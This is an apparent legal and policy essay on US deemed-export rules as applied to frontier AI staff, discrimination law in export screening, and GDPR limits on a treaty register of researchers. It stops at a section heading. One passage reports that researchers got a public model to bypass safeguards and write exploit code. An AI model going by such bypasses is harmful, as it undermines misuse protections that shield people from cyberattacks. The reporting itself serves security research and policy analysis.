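Security clearances apply to people who handle government secrets, but export law also limits what a private company may tell its own foreign staff, even if they have never seen a government secret. If an employee in California explains controlled technology to a foreign engineer in the same office, US law treats the explanation as an export to the engineer's country, known as a deemed export. Chipmakers, aerospace firms and universities have worked under this rule for decades. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used the rule to bar Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two newest models.

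### How the rule works

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the rule as part of the Export Administration Regulations. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a company makes a deemed export when it releases "technology" or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Technology means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, whether it is recorded in a drawing or held in someone's memory. Source code is a program in the form that programmers write. Releasing object code, the form that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, so a foreign engineer can often run a program even when releasing its source code to her would require a license.

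A release can be informal. According to CustomsMobile's copy of *§ 734.15* (2016), it happens when a foreign person inspects something that reveals the technology, or learns about it in conversation or writing. Handing over a password also needs permission if it leads to a release. Boston College's *Key Definitions* lists demonstrations, oral briefings and site visits among its examples.

Permanent residents and protected refugees are exempt, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*, so immigration status matters more than birthplace. For example, a native of China who became a Canadian citizen might now work in San Francisco on a visa. BIS looks only at her most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so telling her about controlled technology is an export to Canada, which seldom needs a license. The State Department, which controls weapons under the International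 Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), counts every citizenship she has ever held. Telling her about a missile part would therefore also be an export to China, which the department refuses as a matter of policy. Once she gets a green card, neither rule applies to her.

Many deemed exports need no license. To find out whether one does, the company looks up the technology on the Commerce Control List and checks whether the reasons for controlling it apply to the person's country. Exceptions let the company share some listed technology with nationals of partner countries, though Just Security notes that no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. Most knowledge about training language models is not on the list. A Biden administration rule added the weights of the most powerful closed models in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped it four months later. A frontier AI company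 could therefore usually discuss its training methods with a Chinese engineer without asking the government.

When a company does need a license, it applies for one person at a time. The application includes the person's résumé, which officials use to assess the risk of diversion, meaning that the technology reaches someone who should not have it. The company also describes the technology, the person's job and its own safeguards, and officials can attach conditions to their approval. BIS must decide an application, or send a dispute between departments to the president, within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company to answer questions. While the application is pending, the employee must stay away from the controlled work. The process has no equivalent of the hearing that a defense contractor's engineer can demand before losing a clearance.

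Employers petitioning for several kinds of skilled-worker visa must also state whether the job will require an export license. The US government therefore already collects forms that link named foreign engineers to controlled technology. These forms are a limited kind of personnel declaration that does not cover Americans.

### Published research and company secrets

The regulations do not cover published information, or information that comes from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Research counts as fundamental if scientists ordinarily publish and share the results widely, and if the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The principle goes back to a 1985 Reagan administration directive, under which the government was to classify federally funded basic research if it needed to control the results, and otherwise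 leave them unrestricted. The current definitions come from BIS's 2016 *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*.

A company can use the exclusion, but it fits universities much better. A Chinese doctoral student at Stanford who trains a model and intends to publish the results can discuss them with anyone in her laboratory. The exclusion doesn't cover methods that engineers at a frontier AI company develop and the company hides from its rivals, because hiding them is a proprietary restriction. A company that stops publishing its methods will lose the exclusion for its newer work, even if the research has not changed. Universities can also lose it by letting a sponsor veto publication. The exclusion covers only what the research produces, so a student who needs a chipmaker's confidential design for an open project may still need a license to see it.

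As a result, the regulations restrict publication least, even though it spreads technology furthest. A company may make a deemed export by showing a model's weights to a single visa holder, but posting them for anyone to download counts as publishing. Free speech protections explain much of this leniency. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. An international ban on AI research would have to stop researchers from publishing, and export law provides almost no basis for that.

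### From June 2 to June 30

Before June, officials had considered keeping foreign staff away from frontier models. The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond* described fears of a crackdown on foreign AI talent. According to Just Security's account of that reporting, officials had floated a ban covering foreign employees at all US labs, but industry objections kept it out of President Trump's June 2 executive order, which set up voluntary government testing of advanced models. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, published on the *Financial Times*'s Chinese site, FT中文网, reported that the industry was still working in the following days to ensure foreign researchers could keep developing such models.

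On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and has strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners who defend computer systems. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to Newstimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The requirement explicitly included deemed exports. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire,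 Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

Anthropic confirmed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, that the directive covered its foreign employees. Albergotti (2026), in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, noted that many of Anthropic's staff are foreign nationals and that rival labs would face the same restrictions if the directive became general policy. Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from all customers. It could more easily determine the status of its own staff, because US employers must record whether each new hire is a citizen, a permanent resident or a foreigner with permission to work.

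Commerce relaxed the order in two stages. On June 26, Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. He wrote in a letter that talks had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for four days a foreign engineer at Anthropic still needed a license to use Fable 5 but not Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

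Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse and more joint research. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the settlement is conditional and that the department keeps the right to require licenses again.

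### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS tell a company, by confidential letter, that it needs a license for an item because military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain it. The order applied to every foreign person in the world, including people with no obvious connection to those services, such as a Canadian engineer in San Francisco. Another law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), finds no precedent for using these powers so broadly.

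The department also had to assume that letting someone use a model releases technology. BIS had taken nearly the opposite view of cloud software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that remote use was not an export as long as the customer received no source code or technology. Congress is considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests at least some legislators think it lacks that power now.

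Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches a similar conclusion from the text of the regulations. A Fable 5 user types a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or source code. BIS itself explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release. Commerce's best reply is distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese companies do this. But the deemed export rule excludes object code, even though programmers can also reconstruct source code from it with enough effort.

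The essay also considers law professor Alan Rozenshtein's theory that an individual answer might count as technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. This would avoid the problem of release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But it would justify controls only on dangerous answers, and Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole.

These arguments help customers more than they help some of Anthropic's own researchers. People who work directly with the weights or the training code see the technology, and the Harvard essay accepts that access to weights is probably a release. The order was therefore legally strongest where it applied to those employees, although Commerce would still have had to show that it had validly controlled the model. A foreign employee who only typed questions into Fable 5 was in much the same legal position as a customer.

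Congress has made such orders hard to challenge in court. The 2018 act exempts export decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which people usually sue federal agencies. A plaintiff has to argue instead that the Commerce Department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

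An Anthropic engineer on a visa could have invoked *Greene v. McElroy*, since the Fifth Amendment also protects foreigners inside the United States. *Greene* required explicit authorization for the government to shut people out of their work on undisclosed evidence, and the 2018 act does not seem to provide it. But Greene lost his clearance because of accusations about him personally, while Lutnick accused no individual engineer. Due process protects people much less against a general rule than against findings about their own conduct, so an order that covers every foreigner may be easier to defend in court on this point than one that names a single suspect.

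In a June 18 letter, members of Congress also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for identifying emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

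### The security reasons and the experts' letter

The government had grounds for concern about these models. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy them, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mayer Brown, which criticizes the legal theory, also thinks the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis.

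The incident that prompted the order was much less alarming. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but anyone with access to those models could check it.

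On June 14, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, published a letter asking the government to lift the controls (ABC News, *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models*, 2026). They argued that the Mythos models are "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but not uniquely good, and that many of the signers regularly use other models for security audits. They also wrote that Chinese models were only months behind and that it was dangerous to take the best tools away from defenders without a good reason. They asked for an open and scientific process for future risk assessments. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said export controls keep the models from allied governments just when those governments are supposed to be using them for cyber defense (The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles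 after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

The experts make a strong case about Fable 5, because other models could do what worried the government, but a weaker one about Mythos 5, given Anthropic's own description of it. A lead of a few months could also matter a lot if attackers used the time to break into unpatched systems.

Neither side said much about employees. The Amazon report concerned outsiders bypassing a public product's safeguards, which excluding a company's foreign researchers does nothing to prevent. Theft by insiders is a better reason to restrict staff. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets to benefit China. But protection against theft depends on who can copy the weights. The June order did not restrict Americans who could copy them, yet it shut out a British researcher who could only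 ask the model questions. A European court would ask why the Commerce Department had not started with the people who could copy the weights. Two weeks after the order, Commerce let Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5, which suggests that it had never considered them the main danger.

### Technology control plans

Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security, want AI companies to manage foreign employees' access through technology control plans, as defense contractors and chipmakers do. BIS looks for six elements in these plans: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training, and self-evaluation.

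Besides vetting staff by level of access, companies would log everything that employees type into internal models and that the models produce. Logging who opened which file, as other industries do, would not be enough for an AI company, because a model can generate controlled information that was never in any file. The logs would deter misuse, help the company detect violations, and give it records to use if it reported one to the government.

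Such logs would be far more revealing than a list of opened files. Engineers use models to draft messages and try out half-formed ideas, and some will ask about their health or their divorce. Khawam and Schnabel leave out this loss of privacy. A company could reduce it by logging only unreleased models and accounts set up for sensitive tests, and by keeping personal use on a separate system. Logging everyone would at least avoid singling out foreigners, but it would put many more people under surveillance.

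For screening, they borrow from the arms-export rules. Section 126.18 of ITAR covers foreign companies that receive American defense technology and employ people of other nationalities. Under its exemption, nationality alone does not bar an employee from access. One way for a company to qualify is to screen employees for "substantive contacts" with prohibited countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with those countries' agents or nationals, and business ties. An American AI company could copy this method but could not rely on the exemption.

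Judging people by their contacts is fairer than judging them by their nationality, but the difference may be small in practice. A Chinese engineer who calls her parents in Chengdu every week and visits them each Lunar New Year has continuing contact with Chinese nationals and travels regularly to China. Section 126.18 presumes that employees with substantive contacts pose a risk of diversion. A company that applied the test strictly would exclude many of the same people as a nationality ban, and would have to collect more information about their families. The test would work better if the company asked about contacts with the Chinese government, its military or rival companies, and left out relatives unless there were signs that they were being pressured.

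Chinese nationals remain the hardest case even with a good plan. They are the largest group of foreign-trained elite AI researchers, and an AI company cannot always tell beforehand whether a model's answer will fall under the Commerce Department's rules, which let the company apply for a license, or the State Department's, under which a license would be refused. This matters most in evaluations where employees try to get a model to help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, because a successful attempt may show the tester controlled information.

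Khawam and Schnabel would probably keep Chinese nationals out of such tests but let them use the models for other work. That restriction is much narrower than the June order and follows from a specific legal risk. But it would exclude people from safety work that few have the expertise to do. A company that assigns work by nationality may also face discrimination claims.

A technology control plan could also help with verification. Its logs would show which employees ran which experiments, which would be more useful than a list of job titles to an inspector looking for banned research. But showing the logs to a Chinese inspector could itself be an export. This problem would arise constantly under the November draft from Scher and colleagues, which has the United States and China run inspections together. Congress or BIS would have to write an exemption, as BIS has done for the inspectors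 who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Licensing by unpublished rules

Commerce has not turned the June order into a general rule about foreign staff, but the government has gained influence over releases through private dealings with companies. On June 26, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told the government who they were. The administration cleared a broad launch in early July. Later that month, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

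The June 2 executive order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing of new models. Lutnick's action ten days later did not strictly contradict the order, because he relied on a different law. Still, a company that has watched the government take a competitor's product off the market will find it hard to refuse a voluntary request. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement voluntary "in name only." The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view in June.

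The administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported at the time that many details were confidential. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for the legal site *Lawfare*, found the framework still unpublished. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A foreign engineer also cannot find out whether it includes anything about company staff.

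The government could publish much without revealing secrets. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* notes that export rules for chips use public measures such as processor speed, and suggests that officials publish similar thresholds for models while keeping the detailed tests classified. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS list the models of concern under its temporary category for items not yet on the control list. Companies could then plan for a license requirement before hiring or assigning someone, and engineers would know about it before taking the job.

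Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Excluded employees would learn from the disclosure why they had lost access. Court review would help them less if only the company could bring a case, since an employer negotiating over its next release may prefer not to sue.

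## Discrimination law when access depends on nationality

Under the deemed export rule, a company with controlled technology has to find out which of its engineers are foreign persons and what countries they come from. Two civil rights statutes limit how it may use this information. The Immigration and Nationality Act (INA) prohibits most employers from choosing staff by citizenship or immigration status. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry.

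A willful export violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, while fines for a first discrimination offense under the INA run from $250 to $2,000 per person before adjustment for inflation. A lawyer who considers just the export penalty will advise companies to hire only citizens, but the Justice Department has repeatedly collected money from companies that did so.

### Whom the two statutes protect

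The INA's ban on citizenship discrimination, in the U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality § 1324b* (2020), leaves out many people who may lawfully work in the United States. It protects citizens, refugees, asylees (people who received asylum after reaching the country) and most permanent residents. Permanent residents lose the protection if they do not apply for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible, which usually happens after five years. Engineers on temporary work visas are not protected. The ban covers hiring, recruitment and firing, but not promotions or assignments.

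Title VII covers assignments and other working conditions too, and it protects visa holders. It applies to most private employers with at least 15 employees, and the INA's own ban on national origin discrimination covers many smaller ones. But Title VII does not forbid citizenship discrimination as such. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled against a Mexican citizen living lawfully in Texas whom a clothing company had refused to hire because she was not an American citizen. A citizenship rule does violate Title VII if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin, as Gilbert Employment Law's *New EEOC Issuance on National Origin Discrimination* (2025) explains.

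If an AI company kept a Chinese engineer on staff but took away her access to a model, while a British colleague on the same visa kept his, she would have no claim under the INA but might have one under Title VII.

### Exceptions for legal requirements and national security

The INA allows citizenship discrimination when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. Export rules do not fall under this exception, because they restrict the release of technology, not hiring. They also use the INA's definition of a "protected individual," as the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out. Anyone who can bring a citizenship claim under the INA can therefore see controlled technology without a license, so export rules give a company no reason to reject that person. A permanent resident who has missed the deadline to apply for citizenship still needs no license, but cannot use the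 INA to challenge a "citizens only" rule.

Title VII has an exception for jobs that truly require a particular national origin, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Citizenship requirements* (2014) tells employers to read strictly. Its national security exception, in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 2000e–2*, matters more here. It lets an employer reject or dismiss someone who does not meet a security requirement for the job under a program based on a statute or executive order. This easily covers security clearances, but probably not vetting that a frontier AI company designs itself, even if the company accepts the White House's voluntary help with it.

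Congress could remove most of these obstacles. If a law implementing an AI treaty required companies to deny certain foreign nationals access to model weights, the INA's exception would apply at once, and Title VII's very likely would too. The two statutes limit voluntary restrictions by companies much more than they would limit a treaty that Congress had written into law.

Title VII can also apply to screening that does not mention nationality. If a test excludes people of one national origin more than others, the employer must show that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, employees can win by proposing a workable alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. They could make this argument against Khawam and Schnabel's test of "substantive contacts" if it counted ordinary family ties, because a narrower test is available. The Trump administration told agencies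 in 2025 to give cases about unequal effects low priority, but individuals can still sue.

### General Motors and the foreign passports

The Justice Department accused General Motors (GM) of requiring permanent residents, until at least September 2021, to show an unexpired foreign passport as part of its export checks before they could start work. The passport served no purpose because it shows a person's country of citizenship, which doesn't matter under export law once that person has a green card. A passport could also be hard to get for someone who had fled the government that issues it.

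From at least July 2019 until May 2021, GM also combined its export checks with Form I-9, which every US employer uses to confirm that a new hire may work in the country. Workers may choose which accepted documents to show for that form, but the combined process made newly hired noncitizens produce particular documents that the form did not require.

In April 2023 GM agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties. It also had to separate the two checks, drop the passport requirement, revise its policies, train its staff and accept monitoring by the department. The department attributed the violations partly to GM's failure to consider the INA while trying to comply with export law.

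### SpaceX and the asylees

In August 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, alleging that from at least September 2018 to May 2022 it had discouraged refugees and asylees from applying and had refused to consider or hire them. In its job postings, SpaceX had wrongly claimed that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green card holders. The jobs at issue included rocket engineer and programmer, but also cook, barista and dishwasher.

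SpaceX hired one asylee among nearly 10,000 people, and did so four months after it learned of the investigation, according to Texas Public Radio's *DOJ sues SpaceX for hiring discrimination against asylum seekers, refugees* (2023). That figure would be more informative with the number of asylees who applied, although the job postings would have kept that number down. The recruiters' notes are better evidence. Wilson Sonsini's summary of the complaint says SpaceX rejected qualified candidates as "ITAR ineligible," but ITAR, the arms-export rules, treats asylees like citizens.

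Michigan Public's *The Justice Department is suing SpaceX for allegedly not hiring refugees* (2023) reported Musk's claim that hiring anyone without permanent residence would have been a crime. In court, SpaceX denied discriminating, said it had hired hundreds of noncitizens, and cited export law's strict limits on its work. Green card holders are also noncitizens, so having hired hundreds of noncitizens does not answer a complaint about asylees. If the Justice Department's allegations are correct, SpaceX had misread the regulations.

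No court decided that question. SpaceX sued to stop the proceedings, which were before an administrative law judge in the Justice Department. In November 2023 Rolando Olvera, a federal judge in Texas, suspended them. He found that the arrangement probably violated the Constitution's rules on appointing officials, because the attorney general could not review the administrative judge's decisions. He thought SpaceX would probably lose its claim to a jury trial, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp v. Bell*. By then the department had issued a rule giving the attorney general that power, and SpaceX challenged the rule too.

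In February 2025, while Musk was advising President Trump, the department dropped the case in a way that bars it from bringing the same charges again. The administrative judge confirmed the dismissal on February 24, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*. A week later, Olvera's court closed SpaceX's own suit as moot. The outcome protects SpaceX, but other companies have no ruling to rely on.

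### What the Justice Department tells employers

The department published a fact sheet with the GM settlement and later revised it as *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024). In it, the department advises employers not to cite export rules as a reason to limit jobs to people of a certain citizenship or immigration status. It says employers should check export status only for jobs that involve controlled items, and explain to workers why they are asking. It also advises them to keep this check separate from Form I-9, store the documents in separate files, and write nothing about export control on the form.

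The separation also has a practical reason, which is that asylees tick the same box on Form I-9 as engineers on temporary visas. A company that sorted its staff by that box would deny access to people who need no license. An employer rushing to obey a sudden order, like the one Anthropic had to obey in June 2026, could easily make that mistake.

The department was still applying the guidance in 2026, although it has moved its announcements of the GM and SpaceX cases to an archive. Its *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* summarizes a January letter in which a Florida staffing company committed to train employees with the fact sheet. In March a manufacturer agreed to correct its incomplete description of who needs no export license. The fact sheet is nonbinding advice and covers only the INA. According to Proskauer's *EEOC Issues Updated Guidance on National Origin Discrimination*, the Equal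 Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, left its 2016 guidance on national origin in effect when it issued new material on bias against American workers in late 2025.

The department's priorities have shifted in the same direction. In August 2026 OpenAI and a subsidiary agreed to pay $3.2 million, nearly nine times GM's penalty, over fewer than ten jobs. The Justice Department's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers* alleges that they favored visa holders they wanted to sponsor for green cards. Employers must look for qualified US workers before sponsoring someone, and OpenAI made applicants for these jobs apply by mail and advertised on late-night radio. In the *Settlement Agreement*, OpenAI denies the findings. An AI company might react by favoring citizens everywhere, but the same section of the INA forbids that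 too.

### Ten posts with access to model weights

Suppose a frontier AI company in California is hiring ten engineers to work directly with the weights of an unreleased model. Suppose also that the Commerce Department requires a license to release those weights to any foreign person, as it did for two Anthropic models in June 2026. The applicants include an American citizen born in Iran, a permanent resident from India, a Russian asylee and a Canadian on a work visa.

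Before advertising jobs, the company should decide which ones require access to the weights. In the advertisement, it can mention export-controlled technology and the possible need for a license, but not "citizens only" or "green card required." On the application form, it can ask everyone whether they may work in the United States and whether they will need visa sponsorship. The law firm Covington suggests asking export questions only after a conditional offer. The law does not require this delay, but it makes it harder for a rejected applicant to argue that citizenship was the reason.

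After the offers, a compliance officer outside the hiring team asks all four applicants on a separate form whether they are a US citizen or national, a permanent resident, a refugee or an asylee. The first three answer yes, and the officer may ask for proof.

- **The citizen** can show a US passport or naturalization certificate. The company has no export reason to ask where she was born or whether she also holds an Iranian passport. If it rejected her over either, it would risk a national origin claim.
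- **The permanent resident** can show his green card. Asking for his Indian passport as well would repeat GM's mistake.
- **The asylee** can show the government's letter granting asylum or an arrival record marked with that status. In 2026 a property management company in Virginia paid an employee $30,000 in back pay after it had refused to accept such a record for Form I-9.

The Canadian answers no, so the officer asks about his citizenship and any permanent residence in other countries, and tells the hiring team only that he needs a license. The company can apply for one or withdraw the offer. Covington advises that an employer may adopt a policy of never seeking licenses if it says so in the job posting and bases the rejection on the license rather than on citizenship. The employer would have to apply the policy evenly, because seeking licenses for Canadians but never for Chinese engineers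 would risk a Title VII claim. A visa holder might also sue under Section 1981, an 1866 civil rights law that the federal appeals court for California interprets to cover discrimination against noncitizens.

Each person completes Form I-9 after accepting the job, and all four again choose which acceptable documents to show. The citizen can use a driver's license and a Social Security card even if the compliance officer has already seen her passport.

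If the company limited all ten posts to citizens, it would violate the INA by excluding the asylee, and also by excluding the permanent resident unless he had missed the deadline to apply for citizenship. In 2021 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $37,008 for restricting 12 mechanic jobs to citizens. A rule limiting jobs to citizens and green card holders, like the one SpaceX allegedly had, would still illegally exclude the asylee. The INA lets an employer prefer a citizen to an equally qualified noncitizen, but under a citizens-only rule the company would reject both men without comparing qualifications.

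If two of the ten engineers also had to do classified work for the Pentagon, the company could limit those two posts to citizens, because security clearances are generally open only to citizens. It could not limit the other eight posts to citizens just for convenience.

As of December 2026, no general license requirement covers model weights, so handling weights does not by itself give a company an export reason to reject the Canadian or to ask any of the four about citizenship. This is a problem for Khawam and Schnabel's proposal that AI companies check most employees' immigration status, because the Justice Department recommends export checks only for jobs that involve controlled items. A company could argue that an unreleased model might give controlled information to anyone who uses it.

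## A register of named researchers under European law

In the European Union, a company needs a legal ground even to give another party a list of its employees. US federal law has no such general rule, so a personnel declaration would raise more legal questions for a company in Munich than for one in San Francisco.

Suppose a frontier AI company in Munich employs 400 researchers, and Germany has joined an AI treaty. Under the treaty, the company must send each researcher's name, role and current projects every three months to an international inspectorate in Geneva, outside the EU. The GDPR covers everything the company does with this data, and the company must be able to prove that it complied.

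### Consent, contract or statute

The researchers' consent would probably not be valid, because the GDPR requires people to give it freely and regulators seldom accept that employees are free to refuse their employer. Researchers could also withdraw their consent at any time. If 12 of the 400 did so, the company would have to leave them off the list, and the inspectorate could no longer rely on it being complete.

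The GDPR also lets a company use personal data when it must do so to perform a contract, but a company can employ a researcher without giving her name to anyone in Geneva. The company might instead claim a "legitimate interest" in reporting. It would then have to weigh that interest against its researchers' rights, and another company might reach a different conclusion.

A compulsory register would therefore have to rest on a legal obligation in EU law or a member state's law. The German parliament would have to write the duty into a statute, or the EU would have to adopt a regulation, because a demand from the inspectorate would not be enough.

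### What the statute must contain

A dispute about school lessons shows how specific the statute would have to be. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the German state of Hesse let pupils follow classes by live video. It asked the pupils or their parents for consent but did not ask the teachers, and the teachers' staff committee sued. The education ministry relied on a state law that let employers use staff data when necessary for the employment relationship.

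In case C-34/21, *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer beim Hessischen Kultusministerium* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that national rules on employee data must add something to the GDPR and include specific measures to protect employees' dignity, interests and fundamental rights. Lawmakers must pay particular attention to transparency, data transfers within corporate groups, and monitoring at work. The Hesse law at issue appeared only to repeat the GDPR's requirement that processing be necessary, and national courts must normally disregard such a rule. Germany's federal law has a very similar clause, and the law firm SKW Schwarz notes that the ruling cast considerable doubt on it.

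The CJEU also held that a rule that fails this test can still stand as the basis for a legal obligation or a public task if it serves a public interest and is proportionate. A register law would probably depend on this, because its purpose is to verify compliance with a treaty, not to manage employment. A clause that merely let companies share "necessary" staff data with inspectors would still be a poor basis. A careful statute would define which researchers it covers, list the facts the company must report, name the inspectorate as the recipient, and forbid any use except verification.

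The register would also need a date for deleting each entry, because the GDPR lets organizations keep identifiable data only as long as they need it. Since Article IX would also cover former researchers, the German government would have to explain what inspectors could still learn from their files years later. It would have to keep the register confidential. In 2022 the CJEU struck down an EU rule that opened registers of companies' real owners to the public.

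### Names, codes or headcounts

Under the GDPR's principle of data minimization, the company may send only what the inspectorate needs, which depends on what the inspectors are trying to find out.

Inspectors could learn a good deal from headcounts about whether the company is hiding a research team. The company could report how many people work on each project, and an auditor could compare the total with the payroll. If the projects add up to 400 people but the company pays 430 research salaries, the inspectors know to ask about the other 30.

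Headcounts would not show people moving between projects. To track such moves, the company could give each researcher a permanent code and either keep the key linking codes to names or deposit it with a German authority. If 25 codes disappeared from every declared project in March while the payroll stayed the same, the inspectors would have a reason to investigate.

A dishonest company could list researchers under plausible projects while they work on something else. To check, inspectors could draw 20 codes at random during a visit and meet those researchers, without taking their names off site. If 40 of the 400 entries were false, the draw would include at least one of them about 88% of the time. If only 10 were false, the chance would be about 40%, though four quarterly draws would raise it to about 87%. These figures assume that inspectors will notice when they meet a falsely listed researcher,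 which is optimistic if the researcher has rehearsed.

Inspectors would find it hard to do without names when following people who change employers or checking whether two companies have declared the same person. These tasks matter more under a ban on research than under a cap on training runs. Even then, the company could reveal only the names of people an inspector has a reason to trace. A government that demanded all 400 names at the outset would have to explain why this more limited disclosure would not work.

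The GDPR still applies if the company replaces names in the file with codes, because the company holds the key and the data therefore remain personal for it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the CJEU held that the data's status for a recipient depends on whether the recipient has realistic means of identifying the people. The case concerned comments from bank shareholders that an EU agency had passed to Deloitte under codes. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks up a European Commission proposal to write a similar approach into the GDPR.

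The inspectorate could easily identify many of the Munich researchers. A company has only one head of reinforcement learning, and her name is on its papers and her LinkedIn page. Codes would protect her only if the company also reported roles in broad groups, such as "researcher" and "manager."

### Sensitive facts

The GDPR prohibits the use of data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, union membership, health or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. A list of names, roles and projects contains little such data, although an entry showing that an engineer spends one day a week on union work would count.

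The prohibition extends to facts that a reader can infer. In 2022 the CJEU applied it to a Lithuanian rule that required the names of officials' partners to be published, because a partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. Location records would raise the same problem on a much larger scale, since they show visits to clinics, mosques and political meetings. If the treaty required inspectors to track researchers' whereabouts, Germany would have to show a substantial public interest and include specific safeguards in its statute.

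Nationality is not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, but the company would still need to show why the inspectorate needed it. A Chinese or Iranian researcher could also challenge unequal treatment under discrimination law.

### What the researchers could find out

Before sending the first file, the company would have to tell its researchers what it was reporting, to whom, for what purpose and for how long. They could ask for a copy of their own entries. The CJEU held in a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service that people can normally demand the names of the recipients, not just a category such as "public bodies."

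A researcher could also have mistakes corrected, which would matter if the company wrongly listed her under a project that the treaty later banned. She could not demand that the company delete an entry the law required. Nor could she use the GDPR's right to object, which applies to data use based on a public task or legitimate interests but not to data use based on a legal obligation.

A member state can restrict these rights by statute for reasons such as national security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate. If inspectors requested names because they suspected the company of running a secret project, they might reasonably ask it not to tell the people concerned. Hiding the register's existence from all 400 researchers would be much harder to justify.

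These rights would be hard to enforce in Geneva because international organizations usually have immunity from national courts. A researcher whose entry leaked there could probably sue only the company or the German authorities, so the treaty would have to create an independent body to hear her complaint.

### Sending the file to Geneva

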